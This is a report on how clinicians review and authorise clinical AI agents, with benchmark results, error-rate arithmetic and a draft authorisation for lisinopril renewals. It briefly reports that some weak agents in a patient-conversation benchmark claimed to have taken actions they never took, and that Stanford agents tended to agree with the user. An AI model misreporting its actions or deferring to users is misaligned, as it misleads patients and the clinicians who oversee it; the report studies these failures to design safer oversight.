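Reviewers approved g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent physicians judged that the reviewers' edits did not improve the quality of the diagnosis in 93.3% of scenarios (the same figure by coincidence) and made it worse in 21.7%. They rated the reviewer's final decision favourably in only half of the cases. The ratings were even lower when humans had taken the history, so poor review is not limited to AI.

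Clinicians can therefore approve most of an agent's drafts even when their review is mediocre, which is a problem for bounded delegation. If an institution gives an agent more authority because clinicians approved 93% of its drafts, that figure may reflect their deference rather than the quality of the drafts.

The reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, which appeared in about one in eight of g-AMIE's notes. In one case, the note omitted the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Anyone can find that mistake by comparing the note with the transcript, but a question that g-AMIE never asked is much harder to notice. g-AMIE covered only 64.2% of the warning symptoms on the examiners' checklists, although even a good clinician would not ask about all of them.

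Reviewing took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had in an earlier study, and reviewers found it tiring, probably in part because g-AMIE's notes were long. Some of the reviewers' apparent failures may come from the study's set-up, since they could not contact the patient themselves and may have edited for billing or readability when the raters were looking for clinical gains. Google also chose scenarios that were harder than average, and a routine renewal would take less effort to check.

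### Whether reviewers keep their skills

A reviewer can catch only the errors she recognises, and regular use of AI may weaken the ability to recognise them, which researchers call deskilling. The most cited evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which reported a risk of deskilling among endoscopists at several centres after they began using AI in colonoscopy. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the effect. It also concerns spotting growths on a video screen, a different skill from judging a prescription.

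At Penda, by contrast, clinicians seem to have learned from the tool's alerts. Among those who could see the alerts, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, though some clinicians may just have learned to write notes that did not set off an alert. Still, a tool that criticises a clinician's own decision plausibly preserves more skill than one that gives her a finished order. To check whether clinicians are keeping their skills, a clinic could have them handle some renewals without the agent and ask a colleague to grade those decisions.

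### How many errors get through

A short calculation helps with planning, although its inputs are invented because none of these experiments provides a catch rate for orders. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 orders a day, five times the renewals at the dozen clinics, and 2% of them are wrong. That makes 20 wrong drafts. Reviewers who catch 60% stop 12 and let 8 through:

1,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.60) = 8

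The catch rate presumably depends on how long reviewers look. The rates in the table are guesses, but the hours are simple arithmetic.

| Seconds per draft | Reviewer hours a day | Assumed catch rate | Errors released a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 30% | 14 |
| 30 | 8.3 | 60% | 8 |
| 60 | 16.7 | 75% | 5 |
| 120 | 33.3 | 85% | 3 |

If these guesses are right, lengthening each review from 10 to 30 seconds takes about 56 minutes of clinicians' time for each extra error caught, and lengthening it from 60 to 120 seconds takes more than eight hours. That much time would be hard to justify for an unchanged dose of lisinopril, but it might be reasonable for a blood thinner.

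A better agent with an error rate of 0.2% would produce two wrong drafts a day. Reviewers who spend 30 seconds on each draft and catch 60% of the errors would have to read for about seven hours to find one. People who see 499 good drafts for every bad one may stop looking closely. If their catch rate fell to 30%, 1.4 errors a day would get through, which is far fewer than 8 but still about 500 a year. Whether that calls for more review or less depends on how serious those errors are.

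A clinic with three hours of reviewing time a day can spend 30 seconds on each of 360 drafts. If it sends its reviewers all 1,000, each draft gets about 11 seconds. To give each reviewed draft 30 seconds, the clinic would have to find more reviewers, let the agent draft fewer orders, or issue a standing authorisation for the safest ones.

### Which review designs have evidence behind them

NSW Health, the Australian state's health service, cautions in its regularly updated evidence summary *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation* that many proposed safeguards are theoretical or come from expert opinion and have not been tried in real health systems. This applies to several popular ideas for improving clinician review.

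Some experimental evidence supports asking clinicians to form their own judgement before they see the agent's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before making up their own minds. Physicians did this too, especially when the model's explanation came first. The benefit may be limited, since health workers in the Nigerian study wrote their own plans first and still filtered the advice badly. For renewals, the screen could show the readings and recent contacts, ask the clinician whether to renew, and only then reveal the agent's draft. This would use up some of the time that A2 saves.

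One small randomised trial supports case-by-case accuracy cues. The evidence for showing reviewers the sources is weaker. Physicians asked for the transcript when Google interviewed ten of them about the review screen. Reviewers with access to the transcript did correct invented details, but nobody compared them with reviewers who lacked it. Still, it would be strange to leave the sources out when they are so easy to include.

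Forcing clinicians to respond to alerts has not worked well on its own. Penda made them open and acknowledge every red alert, yet in the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer problems unresolved than colleagues who never saw the alerts. The proportion left unresolved fell substantially after managers began coaching individuals and showing them how they compared with their peers. Penda did not require a written reason for ignoring an alert. Requiring one might make clinicians think about the alert, or they might just enter a stock phrase such as "reviewed, OK".

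Clinics could also plant errors in the live queue. The trials in Pakistan show that planted errors can reveal automation bias, but they did not test whether planting them keeps reviewers alert in daily work. The method is still worth using to measure how well reviewers catch errors. If a clinic plants 100 errors over a month and reviewers catch 60, the true catch rate probably lies between 50% and 70%. The errors should include omissions, such as a missing phone call, as well as wrong doses. Staff should know that the clinic plants errors, and the record system must block every planted order from reaching a pharmacy.

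The case for workload caps rests on common sense and some indirect support from the fatigue in Google's study, since none of the experiments varied the number of cases per reviewer. If each clinician reviewed drafts for at most two hours a day, at 30 seconds a draft, they could review 240, so the 1,000 drafts would need five reviewers.

### When a click counts as authorisation

A click alone is not the explicit, informed and case-specific approval that Liu and Liu require at A2, because it shows only that someone using a clinician's login pressed a button. Even an attestation, an authenticated statement that the clinician has reviewed the output and accepts it, shows only that she claims to have reviewed it.

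An institution can check several of the conditions from the screen's design and logs. For the lisinopril renewal, the clinician must review this patient's order separately from any others, with the original readings and contacts shown alongside the agent's summary, and have enough time to read them. Refusing or changing the order should be about as easy as approving it, since a clinician who must fill in a form to refuse will refuse less often.

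It is harder to establish whether reviewers are informed in practice, and planted errors are the best available test. If a clinic's reviewers miss most of them, their approvals should not count as case-specific authorisation. The clinic is then running an A3 agent without the limits and audits that a standing authorisation would impose. It should slow the queue until reviewers can check each case properly or, if the evidence on the agent is good enough, openly grant a standing authorisation for those renewals. The required catch rate can vary with the drug, but the clinic should set it before counting the results.

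## How much evidence an agent needs before it may act

Because approvals may reflect deference, a long run of them is weak grounds for a standing authorisation. Before the dozen clinics let the renewal agent release orders itself, they need evidence on four separate points:

- **Decisions.** The agent renews when a careful clinician with the full chart would renew.
- **Execution.** The right order, for the right patient and dose, reaches the pharmacy once.
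- **Recognition.** The agent notices when a case is outside its scope, such as a patient who has reported dizziness, and hands it over.
- **Benefit.** Patients do at least as well as they did before.

An agent can pass one part of an evaluation and fail another. It might rightly decide to renew lisinopril and then send the order twice. It might also handle every step correctly without improving anyone's health, because patients were already getting their tablets on time. Dinc and Ardic likewise want evaluations to cover the whole task, escalation, and performance when conditions change. They think agents often fail because of workflow faults, such as stopping too early or not reporting an ambiguity, rather than a single wrong prediction.

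### What medical questions leave out

Exam-style questions supply the relevant facts and require only an answer in words. At best, they test the easiest form of decision-making. The model doesn't have to find a potassium result, notice that it is fourteen months old, or write an order that the pharmacy's system will accept.

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents gather clinical evidence and act on it. Clinicians wrote 333 cases, and a language model played the patient in each. The agent had 32 turns to ask questions, order tests and record a diagnosis. To pass, it had to diagnose correctly, complete every required action within set constraints and ask about every topic on the clinicians' list. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but passed only 29.4%. The corresponding figures for GPT-6 Astra were 87.4% and 24.3%.

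The pass rule is harsh, since an agent can fail for omitting one question that another clinician might think unnecessary. But most of Opus 5's shortfall came from not completing required actions. It raised 89.9% of the required topics but completed all the required actions in only 44.1% of cases.

Performance on a written case is also a poor predictor of performance in conversation. DeepSeek V4 Pro's diagnostic accuracy was 34.5 percentage points lower when it had to question the patient than when it received the full intake information at once, while GPT-5.4's accuracy was 12.9 points higher in conversation.

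### Tests in simulated health records

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), an early Stanford test of agents in a health record, used 300 physician-written tasks in a simulated record system with 100 de-identified patients. Tasks included looking up a magnesium result, ordering a referral, and checking a patient's potassium and ordering a replacement if it was low. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 69.67% of the tasks. It completed 85% of those that only needed information and 54% of those that needed an action.

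Scores have since risen above 90%. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached 91% on a second version of the benchmark, which gave it better instructions, memory and ready-made tools. *Cura 1T* (2026), a developer's report on its own healthcare model, claims 94.0%, against 93.7% for the best general-purpose model it tested. Before extra training, the developer's model often chose the right action but left out a required field or used a wrong code, so the record system rejected the order.

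These scores are still weak evidence about prescribing. Only three of the 300 original tasks require a medication order, as *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) points out, so an agent could get all three wrong and still score 99%. The original test also never carries out an order. It checks that the agent's message is readable, then replies that the order succeeded without saving anything.

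The benchmark runs each task once, so it cannot show whether a model would place the same orders again. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 50 of the tasks five times each with identical inputs and compared the orders. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at a setting that allows some randomness, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks where the model placed any. In 26 of them it placed an order on some runs and none on others, and in 28 it recorded a different value, dose or test. The researchers chose two small models that a hospital could run on its own hardware, so the rates probably do not apply to the best systems. Any clinic can use the same method by sending the same renewal request through five times and comparing the orders line by line.

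*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) sets much harder work, with 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The tasks take an average of 27 steps in a simulated record system, which does save orders, so graders can check what the agent changed. GPT-5.5 came first among 12 models, completing 46% of tasks, but only 28% in all three of its runs. If its failures had been random, the second figure would have been about 10% (0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46). The model therefore tends to fail on the same tasks each time, and running it again would not fix most of those failures. The tests date from the spring and do not include GPT-6 Astra, so today's best agents may well do better.

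The kinds of failure matter more to a clinic than the ranking. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models the researchers compared closely, rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often they left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When they failed to carry out an action, they had usually written the correct order in their note but never placed it. In the running example, the chart would show lisinopril as renewed, but the pharmacy would have received no order and the woman would be down to her last tablets.

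An agent can infer too much from a chart. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a set of 18,000 test tasks, stresses that a recorded medication request does not establish that the patient received the drug. An agent renewing prescriptions would miss a patient who stopped taking the tablets last winter if it treated four years of orders as proof that the patient had taken them throughout.

Agents that talk to patients need their own tests. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the frontier agents passed 97–99% of simulated conversations on clinical safety. At 200 conversations a day, that rate would still leave two to six failures. Some of the weakest agents claimed to have taken actions that they never took.

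An agent's performance depends partly on the software around the model. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 342 tasks from three benchmarks, with and without extra software that helps them find evidence, confirm that orders went through and stay within their permissions. The extra software improved task success in 19 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. A clinic should therefore test the product as installed, because the model's published score may come from tests with quite different software.

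Tests of recognition are rarer. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes an agent that measures how consistent its own diagnosis is and escalates cases where consistency is low. It was about 90% accurate on its main benchmark, and 98.9% accurate on the roughly half of cases where it was most consistent. This is a useful way to decide what to escalate, but it cannot catch an error that the agent makes every time. If the renewal agent never reads receptionists' notes, it will handle the woman with dizziness the same way each time, so a consistency check will not escalate her case.

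### Studies with real patients

Ardic found in November that research on clinical agents still consists mostly of technical validation and prototypes, with few prospective studies in routine care. These studies tend to cover narrow tasks.

Dora, an automated telephone service in the NHS, calls patients after cataract surgery and asks about redness, pain, vision problems, flashing lights and floaters. Fixed rules turn the answers into a pass or a fail, and a clinician reviews the result (*Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients*). In a multicentre study, Dora identified 94% of the patients who needed further care and correctly cleared 86% of those who did not, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*. If one patient in ten needs further care, 1,000 calls would clear about 780 people, six of them wrongly. A clinic could tolerate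 these errors more easily if patients knew whom to ring when their sight got worse.

In the Netherlands, Dora cleared far fewer patients. *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* reports that one week after surgery Dora found no clinical concerns in 36 patients (41.4%), so clinicians would still have had to call most of the others. Dora's developers now plan a trial in which a large language model holds the conversation in several languages while the decision still follows the fixed rules. The 94% figure comes from the older version and would need to be checked again for the new one.

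Emanuel's group cites *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023), an insulin trial that randomised 32 adults. Patients who used the voice AI reached their best dose sooner and took their insulin as directed 83% of the time, compared with 50% under standard care. This is good evidence of benefit, but 32 people are too few to reveal a rare dangerous dose.

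*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports a randomised crossover trial of a different insulin system, an AI calculator for mealtime doses. Among the 33 patients analysed, it was safe but controlled blood sugar no better than a standard calculator, and patients accepted fewer of its suggestions (78.7% against 93.5%). The two trials' results probably differ partly because the other trial compared its system with waiting for an appointment, which is easier to improve on than a good calculator.

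Benefit may be hard to show for blood pressure too. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health* summarises a trial that randomised 333 adults with uncontrolled hypertension to an AI coaching app or to a tracking app with home monitoring. After six months, systolic pressure was 2.0 mmHg lower with the coaching app, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.9 lower to 0.8 higher, so the coaching may have had no effect. The coaching app gave advice but did not prescribe, whereas a renewal agent might help by preventing gaps in treatment. The clinics could measure that directly by counting the days patients had no tablets.

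A study in a dozen clinics is also unlikely to be large enough to settle by itself whether a renewal agent prevents strokes. Even the large Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues left it uncertain how AI advice affected the odds of treatment failure. The confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08 times the odds without the advice, which is compatible with either a substantial reduction or a slight increase.

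A clinic should also check who funded a study and what the study compared the agent with. OpenAI, for example, funded the earlier Penda work. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) ran through the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026 and compared purpose-built agents with a minimally prompted chatbot. That design can show which software prepares patients better, but not whether patients are better off using either than using no software.

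### From old records to limited delegation

An institution can collect its own evidence in four stages, each of which puts patients at slightly more risk than the one before.

| Stage | What happens to a renewal request | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The agent processes old requests in a copy of the record system | Would it have decided correctly and written a valid order? |
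| Silent running | The agent processes today's requests, but nobody sees or uses its output | Does it work on live data, and where does it differ from clinicians? |
| Approval of every act | A clinician approves each prepared order before release (A2) | Do real orders go through, and do clinicians catch the remaining errors? |
| Limited delegation | The agent releases one narrow class of renewals (A3) | Do patients do as well without case-by-case approval? |

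In a retrospective test, the agent must see only what the chart contained when the request arrived. Otherwise it may find the clinician's decision in a later note and copy it. That decision is not always right, so two clinicians with the full chart should judge the cases where the agent's decision differs. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes a retrospective test of Sentinel, an agent that sorts vital signs sent in by patients at home. Sentinel did well at a cost of $0.34 per reading, but the researchers want prospective trials before anyone concludes that it speeds up care.

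Silent running has an advantage over approval because clinicians decide without seeing the agent's draft, so it cannot sway them. It also exposes the agent to late laboratory results, duplicate charts and anything else missing from the test copy. *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record* (Rodriguez-Nava, Keyes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Stanford that worked inside a real record system and judged whether blood cultures were appropriate. Sensitivity was high but specificity was low, and the results depended on the wording of the prompt and the agents' tendency to agree with the user. However, silent running cannot show how a patient would have answered the agent's questions or how clinicians would have treated its drafts.

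*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports on a randomised trial of Google's AMIE in which general cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of its responses. They caught most of these, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. The researchers still thought it premature to let such models work alone, which seems right given how much depended on the cardiologists catching AMIE's mistakes. For renewals, a second group of clinicians should check a random sample of approved orders against the full chart, so that the agent's record does not depend only on the judgment of the clinicians who approved them.

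Limited delegation can start as an experiment. For six months, the clinics could randomly assign eligible requests to direct release or to approval, then compare wrong orders, days without tablets, and visits for fainting or kidney injury. Utah's pilot is also gradual, starting with approval of every renewal and loosening review later. The experiment should be easy to stop because the approval queue would still be running for the other half of the requests.

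The UK's TrustX scheme is intended to do some of this testing once for many institutions. Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, the University of Cambridge, the Responsible AI Institute and the King's Fund, a health think tank, launched it in December 2025 to verify, deploy and test agents for the NHS and social care. The Responsible AI Institute's *New national Agentic AI initiative launched for health and care* (2025) sets out plans for an open-source "Trust Score", a badge that must be renewed as an agent changes, and live tests with NHS providers, starting at Sussex Partnership Foundation Trust. The first deployments were to be non-clinical.

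A national scheme could pool far more cases than a dozen clinics can and publish failures that a vendor would prefer to keep quiet. But Digital Health's *Initiative launched for the safe use of agentic AI* (2025) reports that founders of health technology companies, including TORTUS and Rapid Health, are helping to design TrustX. The founders know the products well and have an interest in a standard that their products can meet. A badge could reasonably shorten a hospital's retrospective test, but it could not replace silent running, because the badge's testers have not seen that hospital's charts.

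### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent gets through 250 renewals without an error. Its true error rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

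p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if an agent makes no errors in n cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. A run of 250 clean cases therefore rules out only error rates above 3/250, or 1.2%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases. The exact figure is 2,995, which *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates for a different kind of error, false alarms from software that detects AI-written text. Medicine has used the rule for decades. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning against reading too much into zero events to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

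Suppose 40 of the clinics' 200 daily requests are for lisinopril at an unchanged dose and meet every limit. After 250 clean cases, which would take just over six working days, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or about 120 wrong renewals a year. Reaching 3,000 clean cases would take 75 working days and lower that upper limit to about ten a year. Ten errors a year would be a nuisance if the agent renewed prescriptions for 90 days instead of 30, but intolerable if it renewed them for patients with dangerously high potassium.

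The clinics should fix the number of cases and the definition of an error before they start. If they stop as soon as the record looks good, the bound no longer holds. A single error among the 3,000 cases would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%, so they should also decide beforehand whether that counts as a pass.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) bases the number of test cases on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose that deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. Its method would then require 915 clean tests if the harm rate at issue is 1 in 100, and 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000. These requirements are stricter than the rule of three and easier to defend when the harm is serious.

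All these numbers assume independent cases, but software errors tend to come in groups. If one clinic stores phone calls in a field that the agent doesn't read, the agent will miss every call there. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per clinic and ρ measures how alike errors within a clinic are. With 3,000 cases spread evenly over twelve clinics and a ρ of only 0.01, the divisor is about 3.5, so the cases are equivalent to about 860 independent ones and the bound is 0.35%. The clinics have to assume a value for ρ, because they can't estimate it from a record with no errors. Running 50 old requests 60 times each would not help much, since that still tests only 50 patients.

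The bound also applies to the average across all cases, not to any particular group. If 150 of the 3,000 renewals are for people over 80 with reduced kidney function, the bound for them is 2%. If one request in a hundred is outside the agent's scope, 3,000 requests contain about 30 such cases, and even if the agent catches all of them, its miss rate could still be as high as 10%. Building such cases on purpose is more efficient. If the agent caught all of 300 varied ones, including pregnant patients, missing potassium results and complaints of dizziness, the bound for cases of that kind would fall to 1%.

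Average results can improve while results for a dangerous group of cases get worse. *MedToolFault and MedGuard* (2026) tested agents with faulty tools, both with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the Ministral model's overall success rose by nearly 23 percentage points on tasks that involve choosing between courses of action, but among the 504 cases that required an action, unsafe results rose from 172 to 307. On a different set of tasks, the Qwen3.5 model's unsafe results fell from 12 to zero, but the number of tasks it completed also fell, from 481 to 297 out of 732. A test that sets a maximum error rate therefore also needs to set a minimum completion rate, because an agent could avoid releasing any wrong orders by escalating every request.

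A model update undoes much of this work, and changes meant to improve other skills can reduce accuracy. In *Cura 1T*, a version trained specially for record-system tasks scored 97.3%, while the released model, which also had to do well on other benchmarks, scored 94.0%. Few clinics could keep starting again from zero after every update, which would be the strictest approach. A practical compromise is to run the stored test cases through the new version and have clinicians examine every order that differs from the old one. The agent would then again need approval for every act until it has handled a set number of new requests. Clinics that need 75 working days to collect 3,000 cases will never finish if the vendor updates the model every month, so they would have to negotiate less frequent updates or keep the agent at A2.

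## What a written authorisation should contain

Even if three thousand clean cases justify letting the agent release lisinopril renewals, someone still has to write down which patients qualify, what the agent does with everyone else and who can stop it. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) object that teams building agents put such decisions in prompts and software settings, where few clinicians will look. Health systems take more care when they delegate to people, and the documents they use for that are a good starting point.

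### How health systems delegate to people

A hospital grants a surgeon clinical privileges, a list of the procedures she may perform there, based on her training and record. The list is narrower than what her licence allows. US hospitals usually review her first cases closely and reconsider the list every two or three years.

Standing orders, such as flu vaccine protocols, cover a whole class of patients. In US hospitals that take Medicare patients, federal rules require the medical staff and the leaders of nursing and pharmacy to approve each standing order and review it regularly. Soon after the order is carried out, a practitioner responsible for the patient generally still has to sign the resulting entry in the record, so someone sees each case.

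American nurses learn the "five rights" of delegation: the right task, circumstances, person, directions and supervision. The nurse who delegates stays answerable for the patient and may not delegate clinical judgement.

The UK's patient group direction is the most exact of these documents. It allows named nurses, pharmacists and certain other registered professionals to supply a medicine to any patient who fits a written description, without an individual prescription. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 set out what every direction must state:

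- the period during which it applies
- the medicine, with its form, strength, dose, route and frequency, and any limits on quantity or duration
- the clinical situations it covers, the criteria that make a patient eligible and the patients it excludes
- when staff must seek a doctor's advice and how they refer the patient
- any warnings and follow-up
- the records that staff must keep.

A doctor or dentist and a pharmacist sign the direction, and the organisation authorises it.

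The clinics could copy most of this list for their renewal agent, but it would not have the same legal force, because only registered professionals may act under a direction. A registered nurse can also lose her livelihood for ignoring the limits, and her professional code requires her to refuse work she is not competent to do. An agent faces no such penalty and will process whatever fits its instructions, so the authorisation has to name a person who is accountable for the agent.

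A bigger gap in the documents written for human staff is that they rely on the reader's judgement. A direction for a vaccine need not mention a patient who is grey and sweating, because any nurse would stop. An agent's authorisation has to cover such cases, usually with a broad rule that anything unexpected goes to a person. It also needs a version number, which the documents for human staff do not, because an update can replace the agent overnight at all twelve clinics.

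### The scope of practice and the safety case

In their November viewpoint, Liu and Liu adapt a professional's scope of practice to software, using two documents. The automation scope of practice records what the agent may do and under what operating conditions. The autonomy safety case links that authority to evidence from the particular deployment and to the remaining risks. If a supporting condition fails, the institution withholds, downgrades or suspends the action. Keeping two documents makes sense because they have different readers. A duty nurse needs to know within a minute whether the agent should have renewed a prescription, while the committee that approved the agent needs the test results.

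The viewpoint followed a June paper by the same two researchers and Hongxia Pan, *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, which gives a method for filling in the scope:

1. Divide the workflow into separate tasks, such as summarising a chart or reviewing medication.
2. Give each task a tier, based on its clinical risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how much it depends on a physician's judgement.
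3. Require more review if an error could cause severe or irreversible harm, if the output is uncertain or conflicts with a clinician's view, or if bias could distort the decision.
4. Decide who may act on the output, who supervises and when a case needs a second reviewer.

The paper's tiers do not match the A0 to A4 gradient. Tier 0 covers work physicians may not delegate, such as choosing a treatment or a chemotherapy dose. Tier 1 covers drafts and summaries. Tier 2 covers analysis that a physician must accept before anyone acts on it. Tier 3 covers routine steps the software may start within set rules, such as scheduling follow-up. A task moves to a more restrictive tier if the patient becomes unstable or the data are incomplete.

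Prescription renewals are not among the paper's examples. Scheduling is tier 3 and treatment selection is tier 0, so a renewal's tier depends on whether it counts as a new decision. According to the paper, AI output also cannot by itself commit a patient to action. A strict reading of that rule would keep the renewal agent at A2, although the November gradient allows for A3. A hospital that draws on both papers should decide which one to follow.

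Liu and Liu's paper on long-horizon agents is the most detailed guide for the safety case. It describes a related document with four groups of claims. One group covers what the agent may do and what would reduce its authority. Another covers its records, including unfinished tasks, each with a deadline and an owner. A third covers supervision and rescue, and the fourth covers evidence that continues to arrive after launch. Developers supply evidence about the model and its version, but the health system owns the document. That seems right, since no vendor can know whether someone covers for the nurse who takes escalated cases when that nurse is on a break.

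These are proposals, and their authors say that nobody has yet shown that they make care safer or how much work they create.

### Tiers of authority in a discharge agent

Arora and her co-authors come from requirements engineering, the discipline of specifying what software must do before anyone builds it. They propose two documents, one that justifies using an agent at all and one that sets the terms of its authority.

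To justify an agent, a team checks whether the task is open-ended, relies on unstructured information and involves acting across several systems. It also checks whether someone can see when the work is going wrong, whether the team can contain the harm, and whether the agent would outperform simpler software by a margin chosen in advance. The paper's main example is a hypothetical set of agents that prepare patients to leave hospital. One agent reconciles medicines, another deals with insurers and bookings, and a third drafts the discharge instructions, while a coordinating agent divides up the work. The system is justified only if it cuts discharge delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes.

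The second document sorts the system's acts into three tiers:

| Tier | Rule | Discharge system |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | May act without human review | Read the chart, compare medication lists, retrieve schedules |
| Advisory | May propose, but a human must approve | Flag discrepancies, draft discharge instructions |
| Prohibited | May never act, whatever its instructions | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient, change standing medication orders |

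The document also sets conditions for stopping. The discharge system stops if missing chart data remain unresolved for two hours, if a system is unavailable or if a clinician overrides it. When its agents contradict each other, a clinician resolves the conflict. The system deletes its notes on the patient when the episode ends.

The prohibited tier is the most useful part, because a list of permitted acts leaves doubt about anything nobody thought of, such as a substitute drug. The example lacks some details that a hospital would need. The system escalates "after N attempts", with no value for N, and the specification has no expiry date or named owner. Arora and colleagues developed the structure with two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it on a real system.

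Their first document rejects an agent for reviewing computer code, partly because its checks can be listed in advance. Most of the renewal agent's checks can also be listed in advance, so the same objection may apply to it. Ordinary software can compare a dose, a date and a potassium result with fixed limits in the same way every time. A language model is useful for reading free text, such as the receptionist's note about dizziness or the patient's reply to a question.

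The clinics could therefore use fixed rules to decide who is eligible and use the model only to find reasons to stop a renewal. If the model misread a note, it might delay a sound renewal or miss a warning, but it could not override the potassium limit.

*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes a similar division between patients, in which the AI acts alone on cases that meet defined criteria and supports clinicians with the rest. For the clinics, one authorisation therefore has to cover both the renewals the agent releases and those it only prepares.

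### What DCB0160 adds

In England, the DCB0160 standard already covers the safety side of this work for organisations that deploy health IT, and its companion DCB0129 applies to manufacturers. Under DCB0160, a hospital keeps a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how severe and likely the harm is, which controls exist and what risk remains. It also writes a clinical safety case explaining why the system is acceptably safe in that hospital, and appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with knowledge of risk management, who is responsible for the process and approves the documents.

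One hazard is that the renewal agent renews lisinopril for a patient whose blood pressure has become too low. The cause might be that the agent does not read the field containing a relevant phone note, and the harm might be a fall and a broken hip. As controls, the clinics could make the agent search phone notes and ask every patient about dizziness. A patient might still have told nobody about the dizziness and answer the question wrongly, so the log would record that remaining risk and who accepted it.

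The current version, 3.2, took effect on 1 July 2018 (NHS England, *Clinical Risk Management*, 2018), so it predates agents built on language models. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* reports that all 11 focus groups held in 2025 identified serious gaps in the standards, including in AI governance. A public consultation on changes closed on 11 September 2026.

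Health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standard, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Parliament has since created powers to require compliance and to extend that duty to IT suppliers, and NHS England thinks the powers are likely to be used in future versions. In its official advice, the NHS already tells adopters not to adopt technology that fails to meet the standards.

### Where each field comes from

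Together, these documents supply nearly everything that a written authorisation needs, and they cover the AMA's four questions about function, evidence, authority and accountability.

| Field | Source |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Arora and colleagues; patient group directions |
| Autonomy level of each act | Liu and Liu |
| Patients included and excluded | Patient group directions |
| Permitted, approval-only and forbidden acts | Arora and colleagues |
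| Data and tools | Arora and colleagues |
| Evidence and remaining risks | Liu and Liu; DCB0160 |
| Escalation | Patient group directions; Liu and Liu for the backup route |
| Patient notice and choice | *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*; Liu and Liu |
| Named owner | DCB0160; Liu and Liu |
| Approvers | Patient group directions; standing orders |
| Software version | Arora and colleagues |
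| Expiry | Patient group directions; Liu and Liu |
| Suspension and fallback | Liu and Liu; *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* |
| Division between fixed rules and model | Added in this synthesis |
| Daily limit | Added in this synthesis |

A daily limit on the agent's actions, set slightly above normal demand, causes little disruption on an ordinary day and limits the harm if a faulty rule suddenly makes everyone eligible.

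### The completed record for lisinopril renewals

The dozen clinics might fill in the record as follows. The clinical limits and test results are invented, and a real institution's physicians and pharmacists would have to set their own limits.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Renew lisinopril at an unchanged dose for adults whom the twelve clinics already treat for high blood pressure, so that they do not run out of tablets. |
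| Level | A3 for releasing these renewals; A2 for any other order. |
| Patients included | Aged 18 to 79, on the same dose for at least 12 months, with a clinic visit in the past year. Latest blood pressure from the past six months, between 110/60 and 139/89. Potassium of 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L and kidney function (eGFR) of at least 60, both from the past year. |
| Patients excluded | Anyone who is or could become pregnant; has heart failure or kidney disease; has ever had swelling of the face or throat; or takes lithium, potassium supplements or a drug that raises potassium. Anyone with a hospital stay, fall, dizziness or other new symptom since the last renewal or in the past 90 days, whichever is longer. Anyone whose clinician has opted them out. Anyone with missing or conflicting data. |
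| Permitted acts | Ask set questions about symptoms, pregnancy and other medicines. Release one 90-day supply to the patient's usual pharmacy and confirm it to the patient. No more than two releases in a row without a clinician's review. |
| Approval-only acts | Prepare a blood test, a short bridging supply or a renewal that falls outside these limits. |
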